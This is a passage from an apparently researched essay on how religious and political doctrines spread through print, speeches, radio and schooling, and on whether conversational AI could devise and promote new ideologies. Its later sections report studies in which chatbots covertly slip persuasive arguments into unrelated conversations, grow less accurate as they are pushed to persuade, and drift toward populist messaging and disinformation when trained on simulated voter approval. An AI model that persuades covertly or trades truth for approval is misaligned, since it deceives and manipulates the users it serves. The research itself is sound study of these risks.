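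The study's main weakness is that Luther did not choose his contacts at random. Towns that already leaned towards reform may have been keener to send him students or invite him to preach. Becker and colleagues point out that he also wrote to people in hostile cities such as Leipzig and Mainz, and they measured ties before any city had converted. Neither fact rules out earlier sympathy for reform that left no record.

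They also simulated the spread of the Reformation across 328 cities, 68 of which had adopted it by 1530. In one version, a city converted once two of its neighbours on the trade routes had done so. The movement never got beyond the seven cities around Wittenberg where the simulation started, because the area had too few connections to the rest of the Empire. In another version, the movement spread only through Luther's personal ties. To reach 68 cities, it would have had to convert about 56% of the places he had ties to, but the real figure was at most 36%. *Spreading Like Wildfire* (2020), a summary of the work, concludes that his ties and the trade routes together explain much of the Reformation's success. His letters and students started the movement in distant towns, and it then spread to neighbouring towns along trade routes.

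The estimated effects of a press and a personal tie are similar in size when researchers adjust only for recorded differences, although the estimates refer to different years. Rubin's 52 points for a press can't be compared directly with the 12 points for a personal tie, because Rubin's figure uses the distance from Mainz. Print and personal contact also had different roles. A pamphlet could tell people in a distant town what Luther taught, but somebody still had to persuade the council, and a convert like Blarer could do that.

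### Hitler's speeches

Many people at the time believed that Hitler's speeches won elections. Several German states banned him from speaking in public after his failed coup. Between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted its ban, and March 1933, he made 455 public appearances before a total audience of at least 4.5 million. Over the same years, the Nazi Party grew from less than 3% of the vote to become the largest party in Germany.

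Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, tested whether the speeches caused the growth. They compared counties within ten kilometres of a speech with similar counties farther away:

*effect = (change in Nazi vote in visited counties) − (change in Nazi vote in similar unvisited counties)*

Hitler tended to speak in large, closely contested places that were easy to reach. Selb and Munzert therefore matched each county he visited with an unvisited one that he had been about as likely to visit, judging by its size, earlier votes, party membership, distance from an airfield and Goebbels's schedule.

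Most of the estimated effects of Hitler's speeches were within one percentage point of zero. The clear exception was the second round of the presidential election in April 1932, when the government limited the campaign to six days. Hitler chartered a plane and spoke 21 times, while President Hindenburg did not campaign in person. Hitler lost, but the speeches gained him one to two points in the places he visited, according to IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't the Deciding Factor in Nazi Party Rise*.

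This method can only detect differences between places, so it would miss the effect of Hitler's fame as a speaker if that fame raised the Nazi vote equally across Germany. Selb and Munzert think such an effect was limited, because the Nazis had little access to radio and their national newspaper sold few copies. The speeches may also have raised money, recruited members or made the party look energetic without changing how people nearby voted.

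Other kinds of public display may have worked better. *Going Viral* (2025), a study of Nazi marches through Hamburg, finds that the marches raised average support for the party, though some areas turned against it afterwards. A march may win more support than a speech because it shows how many ordinary people have already joined, as well as what the leader thinks.

### The same radio under two governments

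Radio allows a cleaner test, because its political slant reversed while the transmitters stayed in place. German radio avoided politics until 1929, then supported the democratic governments of the Weimar Republic and gave the Nazis almost no airtime. Hitler took control of radio when he became chancellor on 30 January 1933. He had never been on the air before, but he spoke on the radio 16 times in the five weeks before the election of 5 March.

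Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared districts with stronger and weaker radio signals. In simplified form, their model is

*Nazi voteᵢₜ = β × slantₜ × radioᵢₜ + districtᵢ + yearₜ + error*

The slant is 0 in 1928, −1 from 1930 to 1932, when radio broadcasts opposed the Nazis, and +1 in 1933. If *β* is positive, radio moved votes in the direction of its slant. The district and year terms serve the same purpose as the city and year terms in Cantoni's model of German cities.

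Radio moved votes both against the Nazis and toward them. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio, the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in 1930 instead of 18.2%, and 41.0% in March 1933 instead of 43.9%. Five weeks of Nazi broadcasting therefore accounted for about a quarter of the party's gain since November 1932. The effect was modest, but only about a third of households owned a radio even a year later.

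The main objection is that engineers put transmitters where they would reach the most listeners, so districts with good reception were more urban. Adena and colleagues adjusted for population, distance to large cities and earlier votes, and found no relation between signal strength and the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio was still apolitical. The 1933 election was also unfair, since the government had arrested Communist leaders and Nazi supporters were attacking opponents' meetings. That violence would distort the estimate only if it was worse where reception was better.

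The effect of later propaganda depended heavily on listeners' existing views. Once the dictatorship was secure, antisemitic broadcasts led to more denunciations and more hostile letters to *Der Stürmer*, a Nazi newspaper. This effect was strongest in towns with a history of antisemitism, which Adena and colleagues measured partly by whether townspeople had massacred Jews during the Black Death, six centuries earlier. Where Jews had lived without such attacks, the broadcasts had the opposite effect. If the broadcasts had worked only by showing listeners that the state would not punish attacks on Jews, they should not have reduced hostility anywhere. Some listeners therefore seem to have judged the message itself and rejected it.

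### Clubs and budget cuts

The Nazis also spread through ordinary social life. In *Bowling for Fascism* (2017), Shanker Satyanath, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth counted the clubs that 229 German towns and cities had in the 1920s, from choirs and bowling clubs to animal breeders' and veterans' associations. People joined the Nazi Party at least 15% faster where club density was one standard deviation higher. This fits John Lofland and Rodney Stark's finding that converts usually come through friends.

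Clubs were not spread at random, and towns with many of them may have differed from other towns in other ways. Satyanath and colleagues found similar results using evidence of clubs from the 1860s, long before the party existed, but other differences between towns can last that long too. The link between clubs and Nazi recruitment disappeared in states with more stable governments, such as Prussia. Dense networks helped the Nazis recruit where politics was already failing, and presumably could have helped another movement just as well.

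Material conditions affected the vote by amounts at least comparable to radio's. Between 1930 and 1932, during the Depression, Heinrich Brüning's government cut spending and raised taxes. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (2021), by Gregori Galofré-Vilà and colleagues, compared about a thousand districts. An earlier version estimated that the Nazis won 2 to 5 percentage points more of the vote in districts where austerity was one standard deviation more severe. The places with the harshest cuts may also have suffered most from the Depression itself, so the researchers compared neighbouring districts on opposite sides of state borders and found similar results.

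None of these estimates comes close to explaining the Nazis' rise from less than 3% of the vote in 1928 to 37% in July 1932. The Depression hit the whole country, and comparing districts captures only the part of its effect that varied between them.

### A radio priest and a school textbook

Hitler gained from radio only once he ran the government, but Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, used it without holding any office. Coughlin attracted perhaps 30 million listeners in the 1930s with economic populism and, later, open antisemitism. He supported Franklin Roosevelt in 1932 but had turned against him by the 1936 election.

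Tianyi Wang measured the effect of Coughlin's broadcasts in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (2021). Hills block radio signals, so some counties received Coughlin's stations much better than others at the same distance. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote was about two percentage points lower, and the effect was larger among Catholics. Places that heard more of Coughlin in the late 1930s were also more likely to form a branch of the German American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation. Other programmes on those stations could also have affected votes, but they included Roosevelt's own popular radio talks, which should have worked in his favour.

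Coughlin was much less successful at winning votes for a cause of his own. He promised nine million votes for William Lemke, the candidate he backed in 1936, but Lemke received fewer than 900,000, and Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states. Coughlin also depended on stations willing to sell him airtime. In 1939 the American broadcasters' association adopted a code that restricted such sales, and he was off the air within about a year.

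A state that controls the schools can change political views without an orator. China introduced new high school textbooks between 2004 and 2010, partly to shape students' political views, and provinces adopted them in different years. For *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Davide Cantoni, Yuyu Chen and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University. They compared students who had used the new books with slightly older students from the same province who had not, and used provinces that changed in other years to account for general differences between age groups. The new books made students trust government officials more, see China as more democratic and view free markets more sceptically. These effects were moderate, a fraction of a standard deviation.

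These students had just passed a highly competitive exam on the textbooks, so they may have been repeating what they had learned to write. They may also have hidden unwelcome opinions, although students taught from the old textbooks had the same reason to do so. Evidence that the reform changed their behaviour was mixed.

### When a medium converts and when it mobilises

The clearest changes in belief came from long or personal contact. Chinese students used the new textbooks for years, and Luther's students lived in the town where he taught. Hearing Hitler speak for one evening seems to have changed few votes. The Reformation figures, though, measure conversion only indirectly. They record a city's official religion, and a council could adopt the new faith while many residents kept the old one.

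Media more reliably moved people who already leaned towards the message. Coughlin did best among his fellow Catholics, and antisemitic radio was most effective where antisemitism was long established. The exiled German revolutionaries who raised enlistment in the Union Army may be a similar case. Mobilising such people can still change history. A few percentage points can decide a close election, and denunciations sent people to concentration camps. But it requires an audience that already shares part of the doctrine, and the founder of a truly new doctrine doesn't have one.

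When one organisation could decide what everyone heard, control mattered more than eloquence. The Nazis had the same speakers in 1932 and 1933, but radio cost them votes in 1932, before they controlled it, and won them votes in 1933, after they took it over. Nobody controlled print. The Holy Roman Empire consisted of hundreds of cities and principalities, so Überlingen could burn Luther's books but could not stop other cities from printing them. Founders without power therefore gained most from a medium that nobody could shut them out of, while rulers gained most from one they could keep others from using.

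### What is new about conversational AI

Much about chatbots has precedents. Radio reached millions of homes at once, and a government or company could control it. Teachers have always argued with pupils in private. But no earlier medium combined mass reach with individual replies. A chatbot can answer millions of people at the same time, each on the point that troubles them. By comparison, only 152 letters survive from those Luther had sent by the end of 1522 to people outside Wittenberg and Erfurt, the two towns where he had lived.

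AI can also give each person a different version of a message. Everyone who tuned in to a speech by Hitler heard the same words, including people they repelled. A chatbot could adapt its case to what a person already believes, which might avoid some of the backlash that Adena and colleagues found. Opponents would struggle to answer arguments they never heard. One drawback for a movement is that private messages, unlike a march, don't show people how many others agree.

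A change in who controls a chatbot could be much harder to notice than a change in who controls the radio. In February 1933, Germans could hear that the Nazis had taken over their radio. A company or government can change a chatbot's slant overnight by rewriting its system prompt, while the chatbot keeps the same name and manner and still helps with homework and recipes. Textbooks also mix doctrine with useful instruction, but parents and journalists can read a textbook to see what it teaches.

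Presses and transmitters could only spread messages that people had composed, as Luther's printers did with his, but a chatbot can write the doctrine as well as spread it. It still cannot do what Thomas Blarer did when he went home to Konstanz, found allies and won a seat on the council.

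## Can AI systems devise new moral and political frameworks?

The answer depends on how new a framework has to be, and people may raise that standard as AI improves. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, describes a three-year study in which 16 philosophy scholars judged anonymised answers to philosophical questions. As they came to recognise the formal competence of AI, they drew sharper boundaries around what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have understood the systems better, or simply raised their standard. It helps to set the standard before judging AI, using doctrines that people founded.

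### Three grades of novelty

The least novel kind of new ideology is a recombination, which joins parts of existing doctrines. Hong Xiuquan's Taiping religion took its God and commandments from Protestant missionaries, while its plan for distributing land drew on an ancient Chinese text about government.

The middle grade is a new conclusion drawn from values the audience already accepts. Quakers believed that there was something of God in everyone and that they should treat others as they wished to be treated. Benjamin Lay and John Woolman argued that people who believed this could not own slaves. They were asking slaveholders to act consistently with values they already held, though this would mean giving up a great deal.

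The highest grade is a new basic value, the claim that something matters in itself when people had valued it only for its uses or not at all. Deep ecology, which the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess named in 1973, comes close. It holds that the flourishing of non-human life is good in itself. But Jains had taught for more than two thousand years that harming any living thing is wrong, so even this value had precedents.

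Marxism recombined existing ideas and added new conclusions. In an 1852 letter, Marx wrote that he deserved no credit for discovering classes or the struggle between them. He did claim credit for concluding that this struggle would lead to the rule of the workers and then to a classless society. Marxism has influenced far more people than deep ecology has, so an AI system does not have to invent a basic value to match the most influential founders.

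Inventing a new moral or political framework is easier than finding one that people would live by. A short program could complete the sentence "What matters in itself is..." with every noun in the dictionary. Many of the results would be new, but people would live by only a few of them.

### How people rate AI's moral reasoning

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The New York Times column The Ethicist. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 ethical dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, they judged the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. The Psychologist reports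 a similar result from Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, whose 286 participants read ten pairs of moral evaluations and tended to prefer those by AI. Undergraduates wrote the human evaluations, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the AI's high ratings to style.

People who rate a chatbot's moral advice above a professional's may well listen to it. But these ratings are poor evidence of originality, because a rater can reward advice for matching what most people already think. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) offers a related analogy. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would reproduce their common errors, so it would not be good at mathematics. A founder might also do badly on such ratings. For example, few of the Quakers whom Lay spattered with red juice would have called him trustworthy or thoughtful.

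### Do all models give the same answers?

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They concluded that models from different companies converge on the same ideas, which could narrow human creativity if billions of people use them.

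Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. The models compared time to a river in 80.5% of answers, but the rest included many rarer images, such as a pickpocket and a glacier. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics they tried. Jiang's team had counted two answers as similar if their similarity score passed a fixed threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20–32% of pairs expressing different ideas passed it too, apparently because both answered the same request. Pairs in the original study passed two to three times as often, so some of the repetition was real. Neither team compared the models with people.

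Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, did. They took 195 debates from a New York Times forum, with 1,039 essays by human writers, and gave the same questions to five models from different companies. They counted a main argument as unique if no other argument in its group substantially overlapped with it. Larger groups contain more chances of a match, so they calculated how often an argument would look unique in a sample of *m*. If a group has *n* arguments, and *d* of the others match this one, the chance is

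*C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) ÷ C(n − 1, m − 1)*

where *C(a, b)* is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. In a debate with nine essays, for example, an argument that one other writer shares has a 50% chance of looking unique in a sample of five. On average, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'.

That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The newspaper presumably invited its contributors in part because they would disagree. Kim and colleagues also reduced each model's repeated answers to one representative argument, which discarded the rarer ones. When they asked the models for varied essays instead, the unique share rose to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini.

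Even then, a typical model produced only about half of the arguments people had made, and tended to miss the narrower ones. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models at first recommended keeping basic hygiene and dropping the anxiety. When asked for variety, only one of the five produced one contributor's argument that purification rituals are a search for the sacred. But 40–52% of the models' varied arguments matched nothing the human writers had said. Those arguments may still have been old, since each debate had only a handful of contributors.

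Much of the sameness is therefore a default that users can change by asking for variety. A founder who wants an unusual doctrine can ask for fifty and choose one. But people who ask a chatbot a casual moral question will mostly get the conventional answer, and many will get the same one.

### Tests of philosophical originality

AI-written articles have appeared in peer-reviewed philosophy journals, as Weinberg notes in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (2026). But Strohmaier, in *AI for Philosophy* (2026), knew of no well-documented case of AI solving a philosophical problem, and found that models tend to dwell on minor technical points. He still expects AI to drive much of the field, because agents can translate published theories into formal logic and search for counterexamples on a scale no person could manage. Clay's *Building AI That Can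 Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (2026) describes a prototype called Pensatura that already does some of this. It records the premises of each argument and the objections to it, and uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to test arguments once somebody has formalised them.

The *AI Philosophy Competition* is a more direct test. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and judges including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves will announce the results at the end of January. Entrants had to explain how they produced each essay. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) objects that the panel leans towards technical areas of philosophy, where one might expect AI to do better. A good result in those areas would be evidence that AI can draw new conclusions from accepted premises. It would be weaker evidence that AI can devise new basic values, and even an excellent essay can be useless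 as a guide to living.

### Why mathematical proofs do not settle the question

Weinberg's *Those OpenAI Math Results* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 337 AI-generated results on open mathematical problems in October 2026, and that the average one took about three hours of computing. AI can clearly produce ideas that nobody had written down before. But mathematics has an advantage that ethics lacks, because a system can check thousands of attempts at a proof and keep the one that works.

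There is no agreed way to check whether a value system is right. The proof assistant Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that anyone should accept the premises. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines conceptual questions as those with no accessible correct answer and no widely accepted method for finding one. It proposes judging individual arguments instead, since people who disagree about utilitarianism can often agree on whether a particular objection to it is good.

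One of their examples is an argument that appears to derive a moral duty from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore, Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection almost no credit, because the first premise only reports what she believes, and the moral assumption is in the second. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, rated the objection's strength at 0.9 out of 1. More capable models generally did better on the dataset, so current ones probably make fewer such mistakes. But even a perfect judge of arguments could show only which values are consistent with each other, and many incompatible sets of values are internally consistent.

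Using AI as the judge creates further problems. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of automated science, reports that automated rewards match the truth much less closely once nobody can check them mechanically. AI judges can also favour AI-written work. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash gave AI-written hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67 and scientists' own hypotheses 4.36, but the experts' ratings did not support this preference. A search for original doctrines that relied on such a judge might mostly find doctrines that look original to AI.

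### Selecting for approval or spread

Without a way to test whether a doctrine is true, an automated search for doctrines would have to select for something it can measure, such as approval, and that would favour familiar ideas. Kim and colleagues ran six automated evaluators, some trained on human preferences, and all six tended to prefer essays with common arguments over essays with unique ones.

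Selecting doctrines for how well they spread would favour those that win people over and get them to recruit others, whether or not they are true. Doctrines already undergo this kind of selection. The Shakers, a Christian sect, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful now, largely because they required celibacy and so had no children to raise in the faith. Their decline does not show whether their beliefs were true. With simulated audiences, AI could run many rounds of such selection in the time a human movement needs for one.

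El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tried something similar with campaign messages. They gave two small open models, Qwen and Llama, the biographies of real candidates for office and told them to stay truthful. Each model wrote two statements per candidate, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 voters with different personalities, chose between them. El and Zou then trained each model on its winning statements. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the voters' comments. GPT-4o checked the statements for populist rhetoric and disinformation.

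| Model | Wins against its untrained version | Populist statements | Statements with disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 26.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen, trained on winners | 52.4% | 30.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen, trained on winners and comments | 53.0% | 29.9% | 7.2% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 23.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama, trained on winners | 54.2% | 24.5% | 6.4% |
| Llama, trained on winners and comments | 54.9% | 25.0% | 6.4% |

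The model used populist language without being asked to. Before training, it described one candidate as a "defender of our Constitution", and after training it wrote a statement for him attacking "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The changes were small, between one and four percentage points, but they came from a single round of training.

The result for populism is firmer than the one for disinformation. When El and Zou described the simulated voters by age, income and other demographic traits instead of by biography, populism again rose in all four cases, but disinformation did not change on average. In a version with social media posts, training raised Qwen's rate of disinformation from 1.7% to 4.8% but reduced Llama's from 7.8% to 5.5%. So competition for an audience does not always make a model more deceptive. Populism can also express a real grievance without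 being deceptive.

Simulated voters are also a doubtful substitute for real ones. El and Zou tested a sales version on people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to what the simulation had predicted. They ran no such test with real voters, who know things about politics that a simulation may not and can punish a candidate for making things up. Simulated voters may also favor statements written in a style like their own. Even a real voter's preference between two short statements would be weak evidence that the voter would join a movement.

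### The sceptic's case

Sceptics argue that models only average the texts they learned from. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) explains that the probability of each word a model writes depends implicitly on the values of the people who wrote those texts, and *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that models often present other people's reasoning as their own. The sceptics' account fits models' default moral answers fairly well. But developers now also train models in other ways, such as rewarding them for solving problems, and the mathematical results went beyond anything in the training texts. Founders also borrowed most of their material. The objection is strongest when applied to new basic values, because developers have no test for identifying good ones to reward.

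Another objection is that a model has no stake in what it writes. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) warns that AI can produce "an argument that no agent stands behind". This can matter to readers because, as Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) points out, a respected colleague's effort to choose the right words is itself evidence that a text deserves attention. Lay gave up so many comforts that nobody could doubt he meant what he preached. A chatbot cannot make that kind of sacrifice, but a person who adopts its doctrine can, and followers may then judge the doctrine by that person's conduct.

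Finally, a model has no followers. Founders also start without any, but founders such as the missionary Miss Lee went out and recruited them. A widely used chatbot starts with a large audience. Some belief systems have already come out of chatbot conversations, and AI agents might also adopt a doctrine. But most people open a chatbot for help with things like a letter or a recipe, and close it once they have that help.

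## How far can AI shift people's moral and political views?

A chatbot's effect on public opinion depends on how much a conversation about an issue changes people's views and how many people have such a conversation. Most experiments measure only the first. Researchers pay people to discuss an issue with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, then compare their views with those of people who chatted about something neutral. These experiments test overt persuasion, in which the conversation openly aims to change a view. A chatbot can also use stealth persuasion, inserting arguments into conversations about other things.

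### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 adults in the UK, probably the largest study of its kind. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved people by almost 12 points compared with the control group. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, in conversation than through a 200-word message written by the same model.

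The experiments also show how much various changes add:

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| A later version of GPT-4o instead of an earlier one of about the same size | 3.5 points |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models only) | 2.3 points |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of simply to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
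| Information about the user | 0.4 points |

The last row is surprising, because many people have feared that AI would tailor propaganda to each reader. But any chatbot already responds to what a person says, so the figure measures only the extra gain from knowing more about them.

The models persuaded mainly by making many checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, was less effective than a plain instruction to be persuasive. These results may apply less to ideologies, because a model can cite plenty of evidence that wages are falling, but not that equality matters in itself.

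Making the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when the later version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who started out opposed by 26.5, but that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

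The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. Accuracy probably fell because the more claims a model has to make, the fewer true ones it has left to use. A founder who trained a chatbot only to persuade people could therefore make it less truthful without intending to.

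AI persuasion does not reliably move people toward the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, but they became much worse at raising it when the researchers told them to give only accurate information.

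### AI against debaters and canvassers

A 12-point shift means little without a comparison to what a skilled person could achieve. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the conversations were about ten British policy questions. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI system.

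The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Of these debaters, 43 later returned for coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
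|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

AI's lead over the coached debaters came from speed and volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human speed and message length, its lead disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

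The AI systems do not seem to have argued better per word than the debaters. Their advantage might shrink in spoken conversation, where nobody can take in 300 words in a second, or in writing if the debaters could paste in prepared answers, which the experiment did not allow. But most people use chatbots by typing and reading, and a movement running a chatbot would have no reason to slow it down.

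Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

The study also tested whether AI could get people to give money. Participants talked either to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by just under 7 pence and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

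Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants who got another chance to donate about four and a half months after the charity conversations showed no remaining effect from either AI or the human persuaders.

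### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

In all of these experiments, the researchers made sure that the persuasive conversation took place. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead tested what happens when people choose what to talk about. The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After participants had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

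For eight weeks, the chatbot in the stealth group argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It did this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when there was a natural opening. The control group used an unmodified chatbot. A third group did too, but at the end had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

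Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single overt conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote on a ballot measure. Stealth persuasion moved that vote by 1 percentage point, and the overt conversation moved it by 21.

One reason for the difference is that many people never encountered the argument. After five weeks, the topic had come up for only a third of the stealth group. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group had still not encountered the topic by the end. Chatbot users can avoid politics by asking about something else, whereas radio listeners had to switch off or find another station.

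Low exposure only partly explains the small stealth effect, because the estimated effect on people who received the argument was still just 0.068 SD. The mentions were short, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. They were also often weeks old by the final survey, whereas the researchers measured the overt effect within minutes. If the overt effect faded as it did in the 2025 study, where 36–42% was left after a month, it would fall to roughly 0.14 SD, which is still four times the overall stealth effect.

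An earlier test on the same platform suggests that subtle instructions to a chatbot work better when people are discussing the subject the instructions cover. The researchers paid participants to talk about social media with a chatbot instructed to present social media favourably. Participants' views moved by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD of that shift remained three weeks later.

People in the stealth group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that controlled a popular assistant could make it argue harder or more often than this chatbot did, but more users would probably notice.

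### One point from everyone or 21 points from a few

The two effects can add up to the same change in public opinion. The average shift across all users is

*average shift = share of users who have the conversation × shift among those users*

An overt conversation that moves people by 21 points has to reach one user in 21, or about 4.8%, to match a stealth effect of 1 point across all users. For a chatbot with a million users, stealth persuasion on all of them would change about 10,000 votes on balance, and so would overt conversations with about 47,600 of them.

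This comparison is rough. The stealth estimate of 1 point has a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero, or large enough that overt persuasion would need to reach more than one user in six to match it. Using the SD figures instead, the share is about one user in 11. The calculation also assumes that people who choose an overt conversation would respond like those whom researchers assigned to one.

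Few people seem to look for such conversations about politics. In one week in September 2026, about 5.75% of US conversations with Anthropic's model Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues, according to company figures cited by Velez and colleagues. Only 0.5% were about elections or voting, and most people who ask a chatbot about an election probably want information rather than a debate.

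In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that being persuasive is easier than getting people's attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that a campaign using chatbots would pay $48–74 for each voter it persuades, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is useful, but far smaller than one might expect given that the arguments cost almost nothing to produce.

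### Doctrines that people seek out

A doctrine that people seek out largely avoids this problem. Someone who asks a chatbot how to live, or opens one built to explain a particular creed, has already chosen the subject and may return to it every day. The overt effect is then more relevant, and it can matter even if it reaches few people.

Suppose that one in a thousand of the million users seeks out a new doctrine, and that talking to the AI raises agreement with it among these 1,000 people by 21 percentage points. Agreement across all million users rises by only 0.021 points, which no poll could detect, but 210 more people say they agree with the doctrine. Most of them would probably do nothing about it, but Miss Lee's group began with far fewer people. The average shift across a population, which is a good measure of the danger to an election, is therefore a poor measure of whether a sect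 could form.

The same point limits what we can conclude from the lack of visible effects so far. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies, even though every campaign and intelligence agency has access to it. That is a reasonable argument against large effects on elections, but a much weaker one against effects on small groups that nobody is surveying.

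People who seek out a doctrine also differ from the participants in these experiments, many of whom heard arguments against their own views. Seekers may already half agree, so their opinions have less room to change, but they may be readier to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found this pattern among 14,779 UK adults in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. Models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions with their own name and email address, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

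The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while most of the additional signatures came from existing supporters. Emphasising facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures. So a chatbot, like the older media, may convert some people and mobilise others. A new doctrine has few existing supporters to mobilise, but people who seek it out may already be close to supporting it.

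Some chatbots take sides when people ask about changing their faith, and how often they do so depends on the model. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) tested how 20 models reply to people who are considering such a change. Raters scored each reply from strongly discouraging to strongly encouraging. For every religion tested, more than 20% of Grok 4.20's replies were either strongly discouraging or strongly encouraging. For atheism, Buddhism, Jehovah's Witnesses and some others, at least five of six leading models gave such replies at least 10% of the time. The study did not measure whether the replies affected anyone's faith.

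### Chatbots with moral principles

Chatbots might also change the moral principles behind people's opinions. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two chatbots, each built to reason from a different ethical theory.

Utilitarians believe the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Deontologists believe people must follow certain moral rules even when breaking them would have better results. Utilitarians will usually approve of killing one innocent person to save five others, while deontologists will usually object.

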